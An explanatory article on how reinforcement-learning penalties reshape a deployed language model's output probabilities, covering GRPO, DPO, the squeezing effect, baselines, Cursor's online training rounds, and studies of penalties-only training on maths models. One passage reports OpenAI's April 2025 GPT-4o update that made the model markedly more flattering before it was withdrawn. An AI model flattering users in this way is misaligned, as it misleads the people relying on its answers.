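# How continued fine-tuning with negative reward changes a deployed model's behaviour over time

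## Penalties in the training of a model already in use

Continued fine-tuning with negative reward changes a language model after its release. The developer scores outputs the model has produced, often for ordinary users, and adjusts the model to make low-scoring outputs less likely. The developer then releases the adjusted model and repeats the process. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system receives a number for each action and shifts towards actions that earn higher numbers. Modern chat and coding models usually go through some reinforcement learning before release. A few now also go through it afterwards, and Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI models, completes the whole cycle in hours.

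### Probabilities, weights and updates

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum.

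These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of a model whose weights are already useful. It can't change one answer in isolation, because every answer depends on the same weights. Each step changes the weights slightly, which also changes the probabilities of many other answers. A saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint.

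In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$ when the weights are $\theta$. A rollout is one output sampled for training. Its reward is a number given by a person, an automatic check such as a test suite, or a second model trained to imitate people's judgements. A negative reward, or penalty, is a reward below zero.

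Training aims at a higher average reward, and the usual tool is the policy gradient:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The developer moves the weights by a small step in the direction $g = \mathbb{E}[A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$. Here $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the log-probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$. Its gradient with respect to the weights, written $\nabla_\theta$, is a list with one entry per weight that gives the direction of change that would raise this log-probability fastest. The advantage, $A$, is a single number for each output, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over outputs drawn from the policy itself. An output with an advantage of +2 contributes twice as large a step towards making itself more likely as it would with +1, and with −1 it contributes a step towards making itself less likely.

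The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, a reference score that is often the average for the same prompt. Lambert points out that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the particular output, and reduces the noise from estimating the gradient with few samples. Adding ten points to every reward would therefore leave the average update the same. The effect of a reward depends mainly on how it compares with the other rewards for that prompt, and whether it is above or below zero means little by itself.

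Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, builds this comparison into the procedure. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it for a mathematics model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the rule. For each prompt the developer samples a group of $G$ outputs, scores them all, and computes for output $i$

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of that output, $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group spread. Every token in an output gets the same advantage. GRPO also limits how far one batch of data can move the policy: once a penalised token has become less likely by a set factor, it drops out of the update until the developer samples again.

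Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the failure gets an advantage of about −1.73. If all four succeed but one is slightly clumsier and earns 0.99 instead of 1, that rollout also gets about −1.73. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model behind the company's coding agent, cites this magnification as the reason for leaving out the division and using the plain difference from the group's mean.

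Two further quantities describe the policy as a whole. Entropy measures how widely it spreads probability: $-\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$, summed over the possible outputs. If a model gives two possible answers half the probability each, its entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the figure falls to 0.33, and a model that always returns the same answer has an entropy of zero. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

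$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

If $P$ gives two outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $Q$ gives each 0.5, the KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is 0.37. Swapping the two gives 0.51, so the order matters and "distance" is only a loose name for it. Many developers subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the training objective to keep the new policy near a saved reference model. This is called a KL penalty, a confusing name here because it penalizes movement away from the reference model rather than judging any particular output. According to Lambert, KL penalties have become less common in training on problems with checkable answers, where many developers switch them off; Cursor still uses one.

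### Negative reward, negative advantage, rejected answer

People speak of "negative feedback" for three different things, and the differences decide what happens to the model.

The direction of an update depends on the advantage, which is the reward compared with a baseline. A negative reward can still give a positive advantage, and a reward of zero or more can give a negative one. In the GRPO training that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so no reward is negative. Yet in a group with three correct answers and one wrong one, the mean reward is 0.75, so the wrong answer has a negative advantage and the update lowers its probability. *DeepDiver* (2025), a paper on training models to search the web, states the general rule that outputs above the group's average reward get positive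 advantages and those below it get negative ones.

Training can also make a rollout more likely even though its reward is negative. Suppose four rollouts are all poor and receive −1, −1, −1 and −0.2. The mean is −0.8, so the last rollout has an advantage of +0.6 before any division by the standard deviation, and training reinforces it. If all four receive −1, every advantage is zero, and the reward produces no correction on that prompt, however large the penalty.

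A penalty is often only one term in the total reward. Cursor, for example, adds penalties for poor tool calls, such as creating items on a to-do list and leaving them unfinished. A tool call is a request by the model to run something outside itself, like a file search or a terminal command. If a rollout earns 1 point for fixing the bug and loses, say, 0.2 for the unfinished list, it scores 0.8, which is still the best score in a group where every other rollout failed. Training then still reinforces that rollout, but less strongly than it would without the penalty.

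A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or a model has picked over the other. The rejected answer has no score and may be perfectly good; the label records only that the other answer was preferred. A developer can use many such pairs to train a reward model, in which case the rejection affects the policy only later, through the reward model's scores. Or the developer can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. As Lambert derives it, each DPO step combines a push up on the chosen answer with a push down on the rejected one, even if the rejected answer is good, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the two wrongly. The answers also need not come from the model being trained. Some developers take the rejected answers from a much smaller model, so DPO can push down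 sentences that the policy would hardly ever have produced.

### One round at Cursor

Cursor applies these methods to models already in use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Its Composer model is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code on request. Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how the approach was extended to Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026).

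A round is one full cycle from release to release. It begins when Cursor serves a checkpoint to its users, and software in the editor records what they do with the output. For Tab, the main signal is whether the user accepts the suggestion. For Composer, the company tracks several results, including whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The interactions in one Composer round total billions of tokens.

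Cursor's data pipelines then turn users' reactions into rewards, with negative rewards for unwelcome behaviour such as a suggestion the user doesn't accept. The signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch. Cursor uses the rewards to update all of the model's weights. Before deploying the new checkpoint, it runs regression tests to find things that the old version did well and the new one does badly. One of these tests is CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next round starts from users' reactions to it.

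Jackson and colleagues say the whole process takes about five hours. Jain gave 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, but that covers only rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step, so the two figures are not quite comparable. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million would arrive in 1.5 to 2 hours if they were spread evenly.

The haste is necessary because the policy gradient averages over on-policy outputs, meaning outputs of the policy being updated. Each update changes the policy, so the outputs already collected become stale and show how users reacted to a slightly different model. A laboratory can generate new outputs at any time, but it can't generate users' reactions to them, so Jain concludes that new on-policy data requires putting the new model in front of people. Composer's pace also depends on how soon users respond, currently within about an hour of a proposed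 edit. The company expects that interval to grow as agents take on longer jobs.

Production also differs from the laboratory in how many responses are available for comparison. Before release, Cursor trains Composer on simulated tasks and samples a group of solutions to each problem, so that each can be judged against the others. A programmer at work normally sees and reacts to only one suggestion. Accordingly, the formula Jain gives for Tab multiplies the gradient by the reward itself, with no baseline. Under that formula, the sign of the reward determines the direction of each sample's contribution, so a rejection lowers the suggestion's probability however the alternatives would have fared. Jackson and colleagues publish no such formula for Composer, so it is unclear how directly a user's displeasure lowers the probability of Composer's output.

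Jain reports that the retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. In Composer's A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%.

Jain describes most providers as training on fixed datasets or on the judgements of paid raters and releasing a named model every few months. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) similarly describes developers training a model and deploying it as a static artifact, which does not improve from the work it then does. Paid rating continues. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI has contractors grade ChatGPT's answers to real requests on a scale from 1 to 7, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá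 hội thoại trên ChatGPT*.

A deployed model can change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings feed into the company's training. Willison's commentary on OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published under the same title, notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates since its launch. One of those updates, released on 25 April 2025, made the model markedly more flattering, and OpenAI's post dates the start of its withdrawal to 28 April. Training that produced a new checkpoint every five hours could have produced fourteen in those three days.

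Faster cycles are also becoming available to buy. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, has raised $45 million for a platform that automatically retrains open-source models on feedback from its customers' applications.

A programmer may work with one model in the morning and a slightly different one under the same name in the afternoon. When a penalty makes one output less likely, others must become more likely, but the penalty doesn't specify which. How does a single penalty change the probabilities of other outputs, and how do many thousands change them over weeks of training rounds? What happens when a penalty was a mistake, or when the model can avoid it without improving? How can anyone inside or outside the company tell that the behaviour has changed, and why?

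## What one penalty does to the model's probabilities

Suppose a model can give only four answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A user rejects one of them, and the developer makes one update in which that answer has an advantage of −1. Where the lost probability goes depends on how the model turns its internal numbers into probabilities.

### The update, step by step

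The last layer of a language model produces one number per option, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, because only the gaps between logits count. Taking logarithms gives, for answer $y$,

$$\log \pi_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A small increase in $z_y$ raises this log-probability at a rate of $1-\pi_y$. A small increase in the logit of any other answer $i$ enlarges the sum and so lowers it, at a rate of $\pi_i$. The policy gradient multiplies these rates by the advantage, and the developer scales the result by a step size $\eta$. With an advantage of −1, the changes are

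$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,\pi_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

The penalised answer's logit falls, and each other answer's logit rises by $\eta$ times its own probability. The model's existing probabilities therefore determine which answers gain probability.

The table shows this calculation for $\eta = 1$, a far larger step than any developer would take, so that the effect is visible.

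| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Logit change if A is penalised | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Logit change if D is penalised | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.95 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

When A is penalised, it loses probability, the other three gain, and B becomes the most likely, roughly as one would expect. Penalising D also makes B and C less likely, although neither was penalised. D loses less than 0.04 while A gains about 0.08, and the difference comes from B and C. Their probabilities fall even though their logits rise, because A's logit rises more.

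The large step isn't to blame for this. For very small steps, an unpenalised answer $i$ gains probability only if

$$\pi_i + \pi_y > \sum_j \pi_j^2$$

The right-hand side is the probability that two independent samples give the same answer, here 0.365. When D is penalised, B's total is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, slightly below the threshold, so B falls. When C is penalised, B's total is 0.45, so B rises and, apart from C itself, only D falls. When A is penalised, every other answer rises because A's 0.50 alone exceeds 0.365.

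In a real model the options are tokens, and the calculation applies at each position of a penalised answer. The penalty lowers a token's logit by 0.01$\eta$ if its probability was 0.99, and by 0.99$\eta$ if its probability was 0.01. It therefore hardly changes the probabilities of tokens that ordinary grammar makes predictable.

A real model can't adjust its logits one at a time, since it computes them all from shared weights. If only the last layer is trained, the formula still holds, with $\eta$ multiplied by the squared length of the vector that represents the prompt inside the network. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives this case. When all the weights change, the update also affects other prompts and answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) finds that the influence on another answer depends on how similar the network's gradients are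 for the two cases, on that answer's current probability, and on how strongly the penalty distorted the original distribution.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call the pattern in the table's last row the squeezing effect. They prove that penalising an output of a softmax model of this kind always makes that output less likely and the most likely of the other outputs more likely. They also describe how the rest tend to change, with outputs that were already likely gaining probability and unlikely ones losing it. More outputs lose probability when the distribution is more peaked or when the penalised output was rarer to begin with. In the extreme case, every output loses probability except the most likely of those not penalised.

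Ren gives an intuition for why the most likely output gains probability. Under softmax, an output becomes less likely if its own logit falls or if the sum in the denominator grows. Because that sum consists of exponentials, raising the largest logit increases it fastest. The gradient follows the steepest direction, so it raises that logit considerably, whichever output it belongs to.

Ren and Sutherland tested the effect of a single penalty on a small classifier with 50 classes, in three cases. In the first, all classes started near 0.02, and the lost probability spread evenly over the other 49. In the second, most of the probability was on classes 5 to 11, and they penalised class 11, the most likely. The probability went mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the unlikely classes barely changed. In the third, they kept that starting distribution but penalised class 42, which had a probability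 of about 0.00001. The probability of class 11 rose sharply and the rest fell, including classes 6, 9 and 10, which had started with relatively high probabilities. The pattern was more obvious with 1,000 classes. A language model's vocabulary often exceeds 50,000 tokens, and only a few of them make sense at any given point.

To test this on language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 410 million to 2.8 billion weights with DPO, which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They used 5,000 pairs from a public preference dataset and repeated the experiment with a second. Other models or people had written the answers, so the model being trained gave many of them a low probability. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words. Almost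 all of these log-probabilities fell. Those of the chosen answers eventually fell too, which is known as likelihood displacement.

The missing probability went to the model's most probable tokens. Ren and Sutherland took the token the model currently rated most probable at each position of the chosen answer, and summed these tokens' log-probabilities. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers had raised those answers' log-probability more slowly, from −130 to −90. The most probable tokens need not form a good answer, or even a grammatical sentence. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

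That measurement alone doesn't prove the mechanism, because DPO also raises the probability of chosen answers, which could also make a model more confident. Changing the starting point is a better test. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned one model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, which made the rejected answers much less improbable. If squeezing is worst for rare outputs, this should weaken it, and it did. The total for the most likely tokens dropped at the start of DPO and then grew more slowly, and the other answers also lost probability more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT judged this model's answers better than those from the usual procedure in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 did so in 60%. Before DPO, both had slightly favoured the usual procedure.

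*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, also traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks well below the chosen ones. DPO is supposed to shrink the update for such pairs, but the paper argues that it often shrinks it too little. The factor $1-\pi_y$ doesn't shrink the update either, because it approaches 1 as an output becomes rare, so each further penalty lowers the logit by nearly the full step.

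On-policy training avoids much of this, because it can penalise only what the model produces. In the four-answer example, the model produces D in 5% of samples and A in 50%, so most penalties fall on answers whose lost probability spreads more widely than D's. This gives Cursor another reason, besides those in Jain's account, to collect fresh reactions after each update. A suggestion that was common two versions ago may be rare now, so penalising it from old data would be more like penalising D than A.

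### A different formula for the penalty

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, who improved two models' mathematics by training on penalties alone, analyse a slightly different update. They write the loss in terms of a token's probability instead of its log-probability. The gradient of $\pi_y$ is $\pi_y$ times the gradient of $\log \pi_y$, so a penalty now gives

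$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,\pi_y\,\pi_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

The extra factor greatly changes the size of the update at that position but not its direction. Penalising A now has half the effect on the logits, and the four probabilities become 0.41, 0.37, 0.17 and 0.05. Penalising D has a twentieth of the effect. D falls from 0.050 to 0.047, A rises to 0.505, and B and C lose about 0.001 between them. Under this formula, a penalty has less effect as the unwanted output becomes rarer, and penalising a single rare output can't cause severe squeezing at ordinary step sizes.

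That protection is unreliable in practice. According to their appendix, Zhu and colleagues' training code used the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, $\pi_y/\pi_{\text{old}}$, as GRPO does. Immediately after sampling, the two probabilities are equal, so the gradient of the ratio equals the gradient of the log-probability, without the extra $\pi_y$. Rare outputs were protected in those runs mainly because the model rarely produced them.

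Zhu and colleagues describe penalties as redistributing probability to other plausible tokens in proportion to their current likelihood. This is accurate for the logits, but the probabilities can behave differently. The logits for B and C both went up, for example, but both answers became less likely.

### What a baseline adds

With a baseline, the update also raises the probability of some unpenalised outputs, which then replace the penalised one. Suppose that in a group of eight samples, answer A appears four times, B twice, and C and D once each. A grader gives both copies of B a reward of −1 and the other six samples 0. The baseline is the mean reward, −0.25, so each B has an advantage of −0.75 and each of the other six has an advantage of +0.25. Each of those six samples therefore pushes up the probability of its own answer, whereas without the baseline it would have contributed nothing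 to the update.

Each sample's update contains a term proportional to the model's existing probabilities, and these terms cancel over the group because the eight advantages add up to zero. Averaged over the eight samples, with $\eta = 1$ and no division by the standard deviation, A's logit rises by 0.125, B's falls by 0.188, and C's and D's each rise by 0.031. If D hadn't turned up in the group, its logit wouldn't have moved. The model's probabilities still affect the update by determining which answers are sampled.

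Normalising advantages cancels out penalties that are equal across a whole group. Zhu and colleagues trained only on wrong answers, all scored −1, so they switched off their software's default normalisation, which would have erased the entire signal.

The cancellation is exact only if the compared outputs follow the same text. Ren gives the example of a preferred answer that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". The first token follows the same prompt in both, but once the answers diverge, the model predicts from different contexts and the upward and downward pushes no longer offset each other. Ren tested this in a toy model with 16 tokens, trained on random sequences of equal length. Upward pushes alone flattened its predictions, as expected with random tokens. When Ren added an equal number of downward pushes, the predictions became more peaked than at the start.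 Ren concludes that squeezing can build up over long sequences even when rewards and penalties balance.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, find that where one penalty's lost probability goes can predict where training ends up, depending on what else is in the update. They took the answers a model gave at the end of training and returned to earlier checkpoints. At each one, they calculated whether the penalties, considered separately from the rewards, would have made those answers more or less likely. In training that consisted only of penalties, the penalties consistently made the final answers more likely, so they were steering the model towards particular answers.

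Wang and colleagues found no such steering in GRPO or in PPO, an older, related method that gets its baseline from a separate network. Rewarded samples moved the model towards its eventual answers, and penalised samples partly reversed that movement. They took this as a sign that penalties preserve alternatives for longer. Calculating a single update therefore gives the immediate effect of a penalty, but it is a poor guide to the final model when training mixes rewards and penalties.

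### Why the zero point still matters

We can use the softmax formula to check Lambert's result that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Suppose every output earns the same reward $c$. Output $i$ is sampled with probability $\pi_i$, and its logit then changes by $\eta c(1-\pi_i)$. Another output is sampled with probability $1-\pi_i$, and the logit of output $i$ then changes by $-\eta c\,\pi_i$. The expected change is zero for any $c$, positive or negative.

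Developers can only estimate the expected gradient from samples, though, and each update affects what they sample next. For example, suppose a model gives two equally good outputs, X and Y, a probability of 0.5 each, and the developer uses no baseline and updates after every sample with $\eta = 1$. If both outputs always earn +1 and X is sampled first, its probability rises to 0.73. The next sample is then probably X again, which raises its probability to 0.82, so the model can come to favour X just because it was sampled first.

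If X and Y both always earn −1, sampling X first lowers its probability to 0.27. The next sample is probably Y, and penalising Y raises X back to 0.39. There is a 27% chance that the next sample is X again, which would lower it to 0.08. Each sample usually reverses part of the previous change, whereas with positive rewards it usually adds to it. The average change in the logits is zero with either negative or positive rewards, and from any given starting point the variance of that change is also the same.

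*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies this effect in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions with fixed rewards. The agent learned by natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps when the sampled action was improbable. In one problem, the better action earned 1 and the worse earned 0. Subtracting a baseline of −1 made both rewards positive (2 and 1), so whichever action the agent chose became more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that such an agent can go on choosing the worse action forever. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the agent got stuck on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs at three increasing step sizes.

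A second problem had three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent started with a probability of only about 0.006 on the best one. Chung and colleagues compared two baselines, one 0.5 above the value that minimises the variance of the gradient and the other 0.5 below it. Both gave the same variance, so variance couldn't explain any difference in the results. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the action worth 0.7. With the higher one, all of them reached the best action, though sometimes slowly. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, which locks in early choices, and Chung and colleagues call this behaviour committal. They call the behaviour under a high baseline non-committal, since most advantages are then negative and the agent keeps trying other actions.

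The same thing happened in a small maze with three goals of different value. Low baselines made the agent's choices predictable sooner, and with the lowest baseline it ended up reaching no goal. With high baselines, the agent got more reward but still acted somewhat randomly, so it never quite settled on the best route.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the natural policy gradient is certain to converge on the best action when the baseline is the policy's own average reward. The paper attributes this benefit to less aggressive updates, which keep the best action's probability from vanishing before the agent has sampled it often enough. Textbooks usually recommend baselines for reducing noise, but that can't be the whole explanation for this method, because the variance of its gradient estimates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

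None of these experiments involved a language model, and the natural policy gradient exaggerates the problem. Chung and colleagues prove that with the ordinary policy gradient, the agent in the two-action problem eventually finds the better action, although they also saw runs with a negative baseline stay near the worse one for a long time. Larger batches should also help, because averaging over many samples brings each update closer to the expected gradient, which doesn't depend on the zero point.

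The zero point of the reward could matter for Cursor's Tab model, since the formula Jain gives has no baseline. If Cursor added a positive constant to every Tab reward, the expected update would stay the same, but more individual samples would reinforce whatever the model had just suggested. Cursor's very large batches should reduce this effect but can't remove it entirely, because there is normally only one reaction to average for any exact piece of code.

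## What long training on penalties does to accuracy and variety

The softmax formula gives the immediate effect of one penalty. To find out what thousands of penalties do, researchers train copies of the same model on different parts of the feedback. One copy is trained only to make its wrong answers less likely, and another only to make its right answers more likely. Most of these experiments use mathematics or programming problems, where software can check each answer, so their penalties are far more reliable than those a company derives from users' reactions.

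### Pass@k

Accuracy on a single attempt is a poor measure of how varied a model's answers are. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each problem half the time. Both average 50% accuracy on a single attempt. Given ten attempts at each problem, the first model solves only one, while the second almost certainly solves both.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Estimating it from only $k$ answers per problem would be noisy, so researchers usually sample a larger number $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and compute

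$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over problems. If 2 of 10 answers to a problem are correct, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78.

Entropy also measures variety, but it counts nonsense as well as good alternatives, while pass@k at a high $k$ counts only variety that includes correct answers. Users of a deployed model normally see one answer, so pass@1 is closer to their experience. Pass@k at high $k$ matters for later training rounds, because training on a model's own outputs can reinforce only what the model still produces.

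### Learning only from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The model answered 1,024 problems at a time, eight times each. The penalties-only runs ignored the model's right answers and used no baseline or KL penalty. The table gives results in per cent on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a competition with harder problems.

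| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

On MATH, penalties alone gave nearly the same single-attempt accuracy as GRPO, and the model could still solve as many problems in 256 attempts as it could before training. Training on right answers alone also improved single-attempt accuracy, but the share of problems the model failed in all 256 attempts rose from 3.1% to 8.8%. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, and penalties-only training beat GRPO by just one.

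Entropy on the test problems followed the same pattern, staying close to the starting model's under penalties alone, dropping quickly under rewards alone and declining more gradually under PPO and GRPO. All the methods included the same small bonus for high entropy, so the bonus doesn't explain the differences. During training, the penalties-only model also had fewer problems on which all eight answers were right. Zhu and colleagues see this as a sign that it had not become overconfident in the solutions it had already found. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, there is nothing left to penalise, so the updates on that problem stop.

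A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-4B, which can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering ("thinking" mode) or answer without one, and trained and tested it in non-thinking mode. On MATH, penalties alone gave 94.0% at pass@1 and 98.0% at pass@64, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. Rewards alone did not improve the model and clearly lowered its pass@k on MATH. The model already scored 94.5% in thinking mode before this training, so penalties mostly gave it access to an ability it had, and it is less clear that they can teach a new one.

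### Why rewards and penalties differ at all

In theory, penalties-only and rewards-only training should have the same average effect. Penalties-only training scores a wrong answer −1 and a right one 0, while rewards-only training scores them 0 and +1. These scores differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the expected update. The large differences in the table must therefore come from limited samples and details of the procedure, such as making several updates on one batch.

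Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, X and Y, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and one wrong answer, W, with 0.5. If the model produces X and the developer rewards it with one large update ($\eta = 1$), X rises to 0.56 but Y falls to 0.15. If the model produces W and the developer penalises it with an update of the same size, X rises to 0.43 and Y to 0.26. The model is slightly more likely to be right after the reward (72%) than after the penalty (68%), but only the penalty makes both correct solutions more likely. Zhu and colleagues attribute their results to the same effect, in which rewarding a sampled solution suppresses every alternative, including correct ones.

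The example favours penalties because it has only one wrong answer. A real model can be wrong in many ways, and a penalty on one mistake can make another more likely. Whether penalties help then depends on which other answers the model is likely to give.

### The same training on other models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested for this dependence in three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used a different set of mathematics problems and trained for 300 steps, again with eight answers per problem. For comparison, they also trained each model on both positive and negative rewards with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

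Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained with rewards alone or penalties alone, though less than with both. At pass@32, the penalties-only version scored about the same as DAPO, so it showed no advantage in variety over ordinary training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's solutions, kept getting worse as training continued with either alone. It improved steadily only when Tang and colleagues used both.

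The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had not been through instruction training. With penalties alone, its rewards fluctuated without lasting improvement, and it eventually produced garbled text. With rewards alone, it learned to give answers without working them out.

The effect on entropy was more consistent. Training on rewards alone quickly lowered it in the distilled model, while training on penalties alone kept it higher. Answers got shorter with rewards and longer with penalties. Tang and colleagues also counted short sequences of words that had never appeared in the model's earlier answers, and found the most with penalties alone and the fewest with rewards alone. A new sequence may be gibberish rather than a new line of reasoning, so this count, like entropy, can rise while the answers get worse.

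A separate experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied the strength of penalties on individual tokens. Stronger penalties raised entropy when applied to high-probability tokens and lowered it when applied to low-probability ones. This fits the calculation for a single update, in which penalising an already rare output tends to concentrate probability on the most likely output. Penalties therefore preserve variety mainly when they are applied to common mistakes.

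*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the most negative result. Its experiments simplified training to one mathematics problem, one answer per update, and the raw reward in place of an advantage. This setup resembles the bandit problems in which Chung and colleagues studied baselines, with each possible answer as an action. When a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to solve its training problem every time within about 200 updates. Its accuracy on the whole MATH test set rose by up to about 40 percentage points.

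Hu and colleagues then changed the rewards to 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average reward on the training problem stayed near −1, so the model was almost always wrong. Test accuracy kept falling in nearly all runs. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed in the same way.

### Why the results disagree

| Model | Study | Batch size × answers per problem | Effect of penalties alone |
|---|---|---|---|
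| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zhu and colleagues | 1,024 × 8 | Large improvement, variety kept |
| Qwen3-4B | Zhu and colleagues | 1,024 × 8 | Level with GRPO |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Tang and colleagues | 512 × 8 | Improvement, but less than with both signs |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Tang and colleagues | 512 × 8 | Reasoning damaged |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Tang and colleagues | 512 × 8 | No lasting progress, garbled text |
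| Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hu and colleagues | 1 × 1 | Failure to learn, test accuracy falls |

The effect of penalties depends heavily on the model. In both of the larger studies, Qwen2.5-Math-7B benefited from penalties alone, and the clear failures in the second study involved models that the first did not test. Tang and colleagues point to the large amount of reasoning material in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original training. This can't be the full explanation, because the distilled model was also trained on a great deal of reasoning and still got worse. Qwen models are also unusually easy to improve. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random rewards raised their test accuracy, so a gain on a Qwen model is weak evidence that any particular training signal works.

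The lack of a baseline helps explain the bandit result. Hu and colleagues also tested GRPO-style advantages with rewards from 0 to 1, and the models learned. Because these advantages are measured against a baseline, they would be the same with rewards from −1 to 0, so the negative rewards would have worked equally well.

But Zhu and colleagues had no baseline either, and the objective that Tang and colleagues give for their penalties-only runs doesn't include one. Batch size probably explains why these studies' results differ from the bandit experiment's. Averaging over a large batch reduces the influence of the zero point, but there is no averaging when each update uses one answer. A small model that is usually wrong then receives one penalty after another, each of which can shift probability to a different wrong answer. None of the studies varied batch size under negative rewards, so this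 explanation is an inference.

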